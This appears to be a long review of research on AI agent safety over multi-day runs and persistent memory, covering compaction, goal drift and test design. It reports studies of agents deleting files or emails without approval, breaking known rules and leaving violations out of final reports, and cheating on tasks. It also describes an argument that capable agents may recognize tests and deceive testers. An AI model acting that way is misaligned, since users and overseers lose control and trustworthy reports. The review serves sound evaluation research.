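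Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR or Ord fitted, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. To succeed twice, an agent must survive the task's accumulated risk twice. If the hazard is constant, this is as hard as surviving one task twice as long, but if the hazard rises, a task less than twice as long already carries double the risk.

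For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the median estimate was that a task about 1.3 times as long carried double the risk. When Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, the results for all five were inconsistent with a constant or falling hazard. The evidence was weaker in METR's newer data. Five models allowed the same comparison, and the results for three of them pointed to a rising hazard, but when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human baselines, none of ten models did.

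Zhao lists several assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that runs of the same task are independent. The most important one for long runs is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed one task at two lengths, so the results might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Task length is also measured in human time, which differs from the agent's running time. An agent that stops to ask for help may fail the task without harming anyone. The data therefore cannot show whether the coding agent becomes more or less dangerous by the third day. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

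### Where compounding-error models break

A simpler argument implies that long runs must fail. If each step is correct with probability p and every step has to be correct, a run of N steps succeeds with probability pᴺ. At 99 percent per step, the chance of success drops below half after 69 steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of this argument about the tokens a language model writes. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), his estimate is accurate if errors are independent but only rough if they are not, and they are clearly not independent when a model rereads its own output at every step.

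Errors early in a run can make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its history, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with the length of the history but not with the errors in it. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, so it may matter less for current agents, most of which use such models.

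Correcting errors can make an agent much more likely to survive a long run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a model in which a run is clean, contains an error, or has failed for good. A clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step, and a run with an error fails with probability 0.05 per step. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If it corrects an existing error with probability 0.25 per step, about 60 percent do. These numbers are illustrative, but real agents do recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors and found that agents recovered from 56.8 percent of the later ones without help. The share was 76 percent when the earlier error was of the same type and 47.5 percent when it was not.

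Recovery supports a safety claim only if it comes before the harm. The coding agent can notice that it has misread a folder name and correct itself, but if it has already deleted the folder, the claim has failed.

A short test can also miss an error whose consequences appear only after the test ends. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to find where 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems first went wrong. The median fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Most of these runs were short, and because all of them failed, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Still, if a three-day run follows the same pattern, a fault could occur on the first day and cause no visible damage until the third, and a test that stopped in between would record no failure.

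### When tested and real inputs differ

So far the tests and the job have differed only in length. Memory also changes what the model reads. Let x stand for everything in front of the model, including its instructions, the task, the files and any stored notes, and suppose that the chance of harm depends only on x. Then there is a simple limit on how much worse real use can be:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + TV(tests, use)

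TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions give to the same event. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes an equivalent definition that makes the bound easier to understand. If we pair test inputs with real inputs so that as many pairs as possible are identical, TV is the share of pairs that still differ. The two inputs in an identical pair have the same chance of causing a failure, and at worst every real input in the other pairs causes one.

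If no test included memory and 80 percent of real sessions load stored notes, TV is at least 0.8. With a tested failure rate of 1 percent, the upper bound on the real failure rate is then 81 percent or higher. If every real session loads notes, TV is 1 and the bound is 101 percent, which places no limit on the failure rate.

The agent's actual failure rate may be far below 81 percent. If notes raise its failure rate from 1 to 3 percent, for example, the overall rate in use is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 percent. The bound is loose because tests without notes provide no evidence about how much notes matter, and it therefore has to allow for the possibility that they make failure certain. Even a modest number of tests with memory could tighten it a lot. If 300 sessions with a representative sample of notes produced no failures, the developer could lower the worst-case failure rate with notes from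 100 percent to 1 percent.

A developer can estimate TV by sorting inputs into categories. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes taking half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share in evaluation and its share in deployment. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of categories. If 60 percent of the work is bug fixes and 40 percent is new features in both settings, the estimate is zero. If the developer also separates sessions with notes from sessions without them, the estimate can rise to 0.8.

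The bound also assumes that the chance of harm depends only on what the model reads. This assumption fails when a stored note goes out of date but its text stays the same, so the failure rate can rise even if TV is zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews similar bounds for classifiers, which add a term for a comparable problem, where no single classifier does well in both settings.

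More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. This complements the 3/N rule, which covers only harms a tester thought to look for. On a collection of real coding sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring that chance below 10 percent.

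Li and colleagues allow the test inputs to differ from real ones, but only if the tester knows how much more common each input is in use than in testing, and that ratio has an upper limit. The ratio is infinite for an input that occurs in use but never in testing. They also observe that if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, the problem would be "hopeless," because past trials would carry no information about future ones.

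Tests that include accumulated memory appear to be rare, at least in security research. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

### Memory as a problem of induction

A developer can't test every possible sequence of sessions, but there is a standard way to reason about sequences of any length. In mathematics, a proof by induction shows that a statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it. For an agent, the statement is a condition C on its memory, such as "every item marked as verified really was verified." The contract for a single session then has these parts:

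1. The first session starts with a memory that meets C. An empty memory does so automatically.
2. If a session starts with a memory that meets C, it causes harm with probability at most ε.
3. If a session starts with a memory that meets C, it leaves behind a memory that meets C, except with probability at most δ.

Each session's guarantee provides the assumption for the next, so the chance of harm over n sessions is at most nε + (n − 1)δ. An ordinary stateless test estimates ε only for an empty memory, and it doesn't estimate δ because the tester discards the memory when the test ends.

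A failure can develop over two sessions. On Monday, a coding agent copies a data folder to a backup drive but runs out of time to check the copy, so it notes "backup made, not checked." When the session closes, the harness condenses this to "backup made and verified." Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of change, in which the stored text is intact but its meaning has changed. On Tuesday, a user asks the agent to free up space and allows it to delete any folder with a verified backup. The agent deletes the original, but the backup is incomplete.

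A check for deleted files would pass Monday's session, because the agent deleted nothing. On Tuesday the agent acted reasonably given its notes. A tester who repeated Tuesday's request with an empty memory would probably see the agent check the backup first. Part 3 of the contract failed on Monday night, and only a test that compared the memory with what had happened could have caught this.

Small values of δ can matter a great deal. Suppose the agent causes harm in 1 percent of sessions if its memory is sound and in 30 percent if its memory wrongly marks something as "verified," and that 2 percent of sessions introduce such an error. In the second session, the chance of harm is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 30, or about 1.6 percent, which few tests would distinguish from 1 percent. If nobody corrects the notes, there is a 63 percent chance that the memory contains an error by the fiftieth session, and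 the chance of harm in that session is about 19 percent. If a review after each session has a 50 percent chance of repairing a faulty memory, the chance of harm per session levels off at about 2 percent. In this example, reviewing the notes improves safety far more than halving the 1 percent rate that the developer's tests measure.

Induction could also let short tests support claims about long runs. If C is the right condition, and one-session tests start from a good sample of memories that meet it and check whether the memory still meets it at the end, no test has to last fifty sessions. The same reasoning applies within a long run, with the compaction summary in place of the memory file. A developer would still need about 26,800 sessions with neither harm nor a broken condition to bound the total risk over 90 daily sessions at 1 percent. Someone also has to write down C, and no obvious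 list of conditions covers everything that could make a note dangerous.

### Starting tests from aged states

The best argument that short tests carry over to long runs is that the model's weights don't change during a run. A model on the third day and a freshly started copy respond in the same way, apart from chance, if they receive the same text. The state built up over a long run is therefore an input that a tester can supply. To learn how the agent behaves in hour 71, the tester can load a transcript and memory from hour 70, along with a matching copy of the files, and run a one-hour test from there. With enough such tests starting at different points in a run, the tester could estimate the whole hazard curve without assuming its shape.

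This is correct in principle, and it makes long-run testing much cheaper. OpenAI already does something similar for conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, kept the beginning of each one fixed, and had the new model write the next reply. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at any data from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that 11 kinds of misbehavior changed in frequency by more than a factor of 1.5, and that for 8 of them the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. Similar tests are possible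 for agents, and one experiment has used snapshots of agents' memory.

Choosing the starting states is difficult because an agent's history depends on its own earlier actions. A new model that starts from an old model's notes is in a situation it might never have created. The new model may write vaguer notes, or record permissions that the old model would have left out, and the test would miss both. The developer could instead let the new model build up its own history, but that would take as long as the deployment the test is meant to stand in for, unless a simulation speeds up time.

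The number of separate histories also limits what the tests can show. Suppose a developer runs ten agents for three days and starts 100 one-hour tests from each of the resulting states. Even if all 1,000 tests are clean, up to 26 percent of all histories could still be dangerous, at 95 percent confidence. A bound of 3/1,000 would require independent tests, but tests from the same history share the same notes and mistakes. To lower the 26 percent to 1 percent, the developer needs 299 clean histories, however many tests start from each.

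Age alone is a poor guide to which states to test. Wang and colleagues note that in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up. Randomly sampling states from real use preserves how often each kind occurs, but may miss a rare and dangerous note. Searching for bad notes finds more failures, but testers can't use the results to estimate the failure rate in real use unless they know how common such notes are. A developer probably needs both kinds of test, and should say which one produced the rate in its safety claim.

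### Agents that might recognize a test

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in the same state outside one. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, doubt this for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems that choose their actions to achieve distant goals. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance. In a sealed environment, the agent may recognize the test and behave well until it is over. Giving it real opportunities to do damage would make the test more informative, but could cause the harm the test was meant to detect. Since testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, they propose that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

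Longer tests may not help, since three days in a simulated company give an agent more chances than an hour does to notice that the company isn't real.

One reply is that the argument doesn't apply to most of the failures in this section. The coding agent that trusted a false "verified" had no hidden aim and no reason to act differently in a test, so a tester who loaded the same notes would probably see the same mistake. The argument is about agents that are both misaligned and capable enough to plan around their testers, and it doesn't assume that every agent that runs for days is like that.

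Another reply is that models can find tests hard to recognize. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models suspected a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. But it is much easier to stage a single reply to a real conversation than three days of access to a company's servers, colleagues and customers.

Instead of choosing between a sealed test and full access, developers could also deploy an agent with limited permissions and extend them gradually. The early stages are real deployments, so the agent has no test to recognize, and the possible damage is small. This works well for finding mistakes that occur at any level of access. It is less reassuring about an agent that waits for a better opportunity, because it would behave well until the stakes were high enough.

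*Position* (2025) suggests basing regulation instead on the length of the action sequences that an agent carries out autonomously. A regulator could apply such a rule without detecting hidden aims, but the rule would also restrict harmless long jobs.

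## Experiments on a single long run

Suppose that on the first day a user tells the coding agent to delete nothing without asking, and on the third day it deletes a folder. The instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context. Or it may still have been there, and the agent acted against it because its aim had shifted from tidying the project to freeing disk space. An experimenter can test this by restoring the rule to the context and repeating the request. If the agent now obeys, the rule was probably missing. The difference matters for a safety claim because a harness can easily restore a lost rule, but doing so does little for an agent that had the rule all along.

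Researchers have produced both failures in experiments where the model and the task stay fixed and only the earlier part of the run changes.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models act as portfolio managers at an invented firm. In each simulated quarter, the agent received prices, news and emails, and bought or sold stocks. Its standing instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The emails and news articles contained complaints and arguments in favor of the other goal, but never an order to switch to it.

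The drift score is how far the share of the agent's budget invested in stocks that fit its goal falls under pressure. An agent that invests 80 percent in such stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2. Over 30 quarters of pressure, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that began by calling the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a manager told only to maximize profits might think that the wishes of the firm's clients still matter.

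In a harder version, the agent is told to pursue profits first, as a means to an end, and return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a set size. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 simulations, even after a profit phase of about 90,000 tokens. The paper's main positive result, that the best agent kept "nearly perfect goal adherence" for over 100,000 tokens, is based on this finding. That description fits the agent's purchases better than its holdings, because in the longest runs with pressure it failed to sell many of the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier. Their share of its portfolio ended 72 percentage points above the level in an undisturbed run. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without any pressure.

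The agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. The coding agent could fail in the same way by switching off a backup during a repair and never switching it back on, which a test for forbidden actions alone would miss.

To find the cause, the researchers changed the history that the agents carried into the last ten quarters. When they replaced the profit phase with a meaningless token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so context length alone explains little of it. When they emptied the context but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. The most likely remaining cause is the record of the agent's own past behavior, and Arike and colleagues propose that models tend to continue the patterns in that record.

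They also tested this idea directly by replacing the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more random replies the history contained, the less reliably the agents returned to their goal. But most of the correlations with drift in the main experiment were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that answers in gibberish because its history is full of gibberish has also stopped doing the task at all, which is different from adopting a new goal. The experiment with the emptied context is more convincing, though it used only ten runs per setting.

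### Drift inherited from another agent

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well that the researchers advised against using their test to compare future frontier models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) still used the same simulation, but made it harder and tested five newer models, two of them both with and without a written reasoning step. All scored zero, apart from minor fluctuations, under 30 quarters of direct pressure.

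The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal, and gave its whole history to each newer model, which ran the fund for ten more. Starting from this aged state produced different results from starting clean. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

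When the goal switched after 16 quarters in the inherited history, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten quarters. When it switched after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models mostly bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, so they again failed through inaction.

The researchers also changed an agent's standing instructions in the middle of a run, from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. Claude with reasoning switched well, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A deployer who plans to correct a long-running agent by editing its instructions should probably test whether the edit works on an agent that has already worked under the old ones.

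The handover results support only limited conclusions. The 30-quarter version used only one GPT-4o mini history, which each model continued ten times. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well from a history of drift under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have made recovery easier. The newer models might also never have produced such a history themselves, although handovers of this kind happen when a company upgrades a model mid-project or lets a cheap model start a job.

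A test with coding agents comes closer to ordinary work. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing rule that favored one value over another. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one case the rule was to skip a security check to save time. GPT-5 mini at first followed this rule in every run, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. When the rule was to perform the check and the comments favored speed, the model drifted little from the rule.

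The result matters for a safety claim, even though many developers would welcome an agent that refuses to skip security checks, because a test of only the first request would have shown perfect obedience. In one case the change went the other way, and Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from a privacy rule under pressure. The experiment can't separate the effect of the run's length from the effect of the growing number of arguments the agent had read. Without those arguments, most of the deliberate violations disappeared.

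### Rules that stay in the context

In some experiments, the context grows without anyone arguing with the agent. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models in a scripted session about a faulty web service. Early on, the agent reads a policy file with three things it must do, such as quoting an incident number, and five it must not do, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a long report in which the agent could break every rule.

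Mistral Large 3 obeyed a prohibition on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It quoted the incident number every time. Someone who monitored the agent only by looking for the incident number would have seen perfect compliance while the agent was breaking the prohibition. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns, and at least every ten turns for this model.

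The title claims more than the data support. Only four models have results for each rule separately, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost none of the rules. In the other three, compliance declined mostly on the rule about bullet points. They nearly always obeyed the rule against the word "however," and Qwen 3.5 often left out a closing tag that it was required to put on every reply. Nobody has shown that compliance with a rule against revealing passwords declines as it does with a formatting rule.

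The agent is probably copying its earlier replies, each of which contains an incident number. Obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy, but a single violation adds an example to the transcript. This would be the same continuation of past patterns that Arike and colleagues proposed. Gamage instead favors the explanation that the policy file gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates, but the experiment can't rule out copying.

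A long context can also change how often agents refuse harmful requests. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) took tasks from AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful tasks for agents, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the tasks without padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but by half according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

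With that much padding, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so it was unlikely to carry out a harmful plan even though its refusal rate fell. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for a real history. The safest conclusion is that a refusal rate from short tests is weak evidence about the rate in a long context, which could be higher or lower.

### Rules lost in compaction

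So far the rule has stayed in the context. Compaction can remove it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, isolates this effect with episodes that all follow the same steps:

1. An early message states a rule, for example that the agent must never email anyone outside the company.
2. The agent works through harmless filler until the history exceeds a set budget.
3. The harness replaces the older messages with a short summary.
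4. A user asks for something that the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, and supplies everything the agent needs to do it.
5. A program checks the agent's action for the forbidden effect, in this case an outside address.

Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent did the forbidden thing under the three conditions most relevant here.

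| Model | No rule stated | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke the rule in 189 episodes while it was visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of episodes. DeepSeek and Kimi then broke it more often than when nobody had stated a rule. Chen attributes this to summaries that make the pending task look normal, but each rate is based on 27 episodes, so the difference could also be chance. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule after compaction, but with so few episodes, its true rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

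Whether the summary kept the rule explains most of this. For five of the models, an AI judge read each summary to check whether the rule was still there. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it was present, but broke it in 38 percent of the 315 episodes where it was missing. Some of these episodes included text designed to make the summary omit the rule, so the figures show the link between losing a rule and breaking it, not how often ordinary compaction loses one. A cruder keyword check across all seven models found that agents broke the rule in 1 percent of episodes where it was present and 43 percent where it was missing.

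The effect of compaction depended heavily on the kind of rule. In the five tasks with house rules that a model could not guess, such as a spending limit of 100 dollars or a requirement to write in English, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. In the other four, which used norms that models have mostly absorbed in training, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, it raised them by 6 points. A model that refuses on its own doesn't need the rule in its context. Developers' safety tests tend to cover these ingrained norms, because a developer can't know every customer's house rules, so the tests could find few violations even when they include compaction.

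The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Many harnesses keep the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the context, out of compaction. When Chen put the house rules there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

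### Summarizer and agent

In another experiment, Chen varied the model that writes the summary separately from the model that acts on it. Chen tested every combination of three models in the two roles, with 15 episodes per combination and only house rules. The percentages are violation rates.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
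| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. With DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in about half of the episodes. The summarizer matters more than the agent, but both affect the result. Averaged across the table, the violation rate ranges from 9 to 60 percent depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29 to 55 percent depending on which model acted on it. Chen's conclusion that the failure depends on the summarizer and not on the agent goes a little too far. A developer's test of one model with its own summaries would therefore not cover a deployment where a cheaper model writes them to save money.

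Chen also checked whether the longer history, rather than the missing rule, could have caused the violations. GLM never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is strong evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations. But 5,900 tokens is a small fraction of the context lengths at which Hadeliya and colleagues saw refusals change, so the result doesn't rule out effects of length in general, although Chen suggests it does.

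*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar comparison across ten kinds of work and five models. Agents under pressure overstepped their authority in 62 percent of 250 runs when they had a degraded version of their constraints, and in none when the original constraints were available throughout and everything else was the same.

### Putting the rule back

To keep rules from being lost, Chen's harness copies each one into a protected list and inserts it word for word after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The agents still completed 99 percent of similar requests that the rules allowed, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. An attacker's text can make summaries drop the rules more often, and re-inserting the rules does not stop every such attack.

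The method works only for rules that can be quoted, so it cannot protect an unstated understanding that built up over a long conversation. For rules that can be quoted, it makes part of a safety claim easy to check. The earlier argument by induction required a condition that each step of a run preserves, and a harness can enforce the condition "the context still contains every standing rule" without predicting anything about the model.

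Another experiment suggests that this condition is not always enough. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue," it deleted emails in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lost the rule, or 37 percent, almost the same as Chen's figure. But it also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept it. When the researchers restated the rule right after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still ended in unapproved deletions.

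In the session that the paper describes in detail, the summary left out the rule and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email. If this was common, it could explain why restating the rule only halved the problem, since the agent would have its rule back but still have the wrong task. Compaction can evidently change an agent's task as well as remove a rule, so a harness should probably protect the original statement of the task as well as the prohibitions.

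Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured how many rules survive compaction. Across chat, tool use and research, the summaries kept an average of 17 percent. In tool use, they kept about 90 percent when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and less as it grew toward 100,000. Over 90 percent survived in each setting when a small separate model read only the user's messages and kept a list of the rules.

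### How far these results carry over

These experiments are good at identifying causes. The same agent receives the same request with and without the rule, so little else could explain the difference. The experiments are much less informative about how often the failure occurs in practice.

Chen's episodes are short enough that a real agent would complete one in minutes. The summaries had a deliberately tight word limit. When Chen tightened it from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Stronger models than the seven in the study are now available. On the other hand, each main episode had only one compaction, and a run of several days could have dozens. In a supplementary test, violations rose to 78 percent after four rounds of compaction.

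The 30 percent is also a conditional rate, because every episode ends with a request that the rule forbids. In real work such a request may never come, or may come while the rule is still in the agent's context. If one run in 50 includes a forbidden request after compaction, and the agent complies with 30 percent of them, the failure rate per run is 0.6 percent. The coding agent's 300 clean tests could not have excluded a rate that low. A developer can't calculate a customer's failure rate from the experiment alone, because how often such requests occur depends on the deployment.

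*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) begins to close some of these gaps by testing stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks with time limits of 6 to 10 hours. These experiments too forced compaction earlier than a harness normally would, in some settings 15 to 28 times per run. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary was missing about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing an average of 0.5 rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

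However, losing the rules did not explain the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the context. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating could instead lead to the loss of rules, since an agent in the middle of cheating has little reason to copy the rule against it into a summary. Researchers who counted only missing rules and violations would have found both in the same runs and might have blamed compaction.

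They also examined 44 real coding sessions, with 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of these, compared with 17 percent in the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Summaries dropped 6 percent of instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover what it was building from the files on disk, but nothing there records that the user wanted one folder left untouched. OpenAI has also reported forgotten instructions in real use.

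This unevenness helps explain why developers might not notice the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores. A benchmark that rewards only finished work would give an agent the same score even if it had forgotten every prohibition. Compaction can still harm performance on other tasks. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which resumes tasks from compacted histories of successful runs, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 5, completed 68.5 percent of the tasks.

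### Agents that know the rule and break it

Several studies from autumn 2026 look at agents that break rules they have just read. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent does office work after the user has left, and the harness prompts it to continue whenever it stops before the task is complete. Finishing requires an approval or a customer's consent that the agent doesn't have. Almost all violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context, and in most of the runs checked for this, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agent's final report often omitted the violation.

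In this case the agent still has the rule and is still pursuing the task it received, but it puts finishing ahead of the rule. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) measured how much the harness contributes to this, using tasks that no agent could complete within the rules. Adding a harness that pushes the agent to finish raised the violation rate from 38.9 to 68.8 percent across three models. The rate was also lower with a user who asked for the basis of each action (41.7 percent) than with users who stayed silent, agreed with everything or delegated the decision (53.7 percent).

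Without a push of this kind, agents tend to stop long runs early, but the push also makes them more likely to break a rule that stands in the way. Short tests with an attentive user leave out both the push and the user's absence. A developer could add both to a short test, so this risk is easier to test for than most effects of a long run.

Breaches also don't seem to be concentrated at the end of a run. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care on behalf of patients. Among runs that reached all the required outcomes but broke a permission rule, the median first breach came 42 percent of the way through, and about a third of first breaches came in the first third of the run. If the risk of a first breach were constant, the median would fall slightly before the halfway point, so these runs give no sign that the risk climbs steeply toward the end. A breach occurred in 29 percent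 of the runs in which the agent had read the guidance on consent and 39 percent of those in which it had not, so reading the rule helped less than one might hope. Re-inserting a rule after compaction gives an agent another chance to read it, but many agents in these runs had read the rule and still broke it.

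## Experiments on memory kept between sessions

An agent with persistent memory may cause more trouble over time for reasons unrelated to its memory. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave an email assistant 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, once with memory and once without, and counted the replies that leaked private information, made unauthorized promises or broke similar rules. As the company neared collapse, the messages became more frequent and more sensitive, and violations increased for both versions of the assistant. Someone who tested only the version with memory could have wrongly attributed the increase to memory rather than to the change in the messages.

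### Fixed requests and frozen memories

The researchers' remedy is to keep the requests the same and change only the memory. For each memory design, they follow these steps:

1. Start the agent with an empty memory and replay the first 200 messages of a stream, so that it stores whatever it normally would.
2. Freeze the memory and give the agent 40 fixed test requests, without letting it store anything from them.
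3. Give the same model the same requests with no memory at all.
4. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
5. Start again with the first 400 messages, then 600, and so on.

The requests never change, so harder requests can't explain a rising rate. This design applies the idea of testing from aged states and adds a matched run with no history.

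The study uses two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for an assistant at a medical practice and one for an assistant to a university registrar, and real Enron mailboxes. None of the messages is an attack. The researchers compared eight memory designs that differ in what they keep, what they summarize and how they search.

On the synthetic streams, designs that search widely through a long history reached memory-induced violation rates of 0.3 to 0.5. The design that keeps only the most recent items mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the stream was. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but they also rose with the size of the memory. The designs ranked in the same order on both.

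A wide search can find entries that resemble the request but belong to someone else. In the researchers' example, the assistant answers a diabetic patient's question about medication using another diabetic patient's records. An assistant that remembers only the last few messages rarely has the wrong records available.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also blame summaries. In their example, the memory holds one email granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another granting a colleague £25,000. The system condenses these into a range for all European staff, and when a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between designs supports it less well than it supports the effect of wide search. One of the designs whose rate rose quickly never summarizes anything. In another, summaries make up only about 15 percent of what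 the agent retrieves, by the researchers' scoring.

To check whether the order of events mattered, the researchers shuffled the streams, first in blocks of 50 messages and then message by message. The upward trend persisted in both cases, although one design that arranges its entries in a tree had a much lower rate after the message-by-message shuffle. For most designs, the memory's contents matter more than the order in which they arrived, so testers could build a useful test memory without reproducing the exact sequence of a real deployment.

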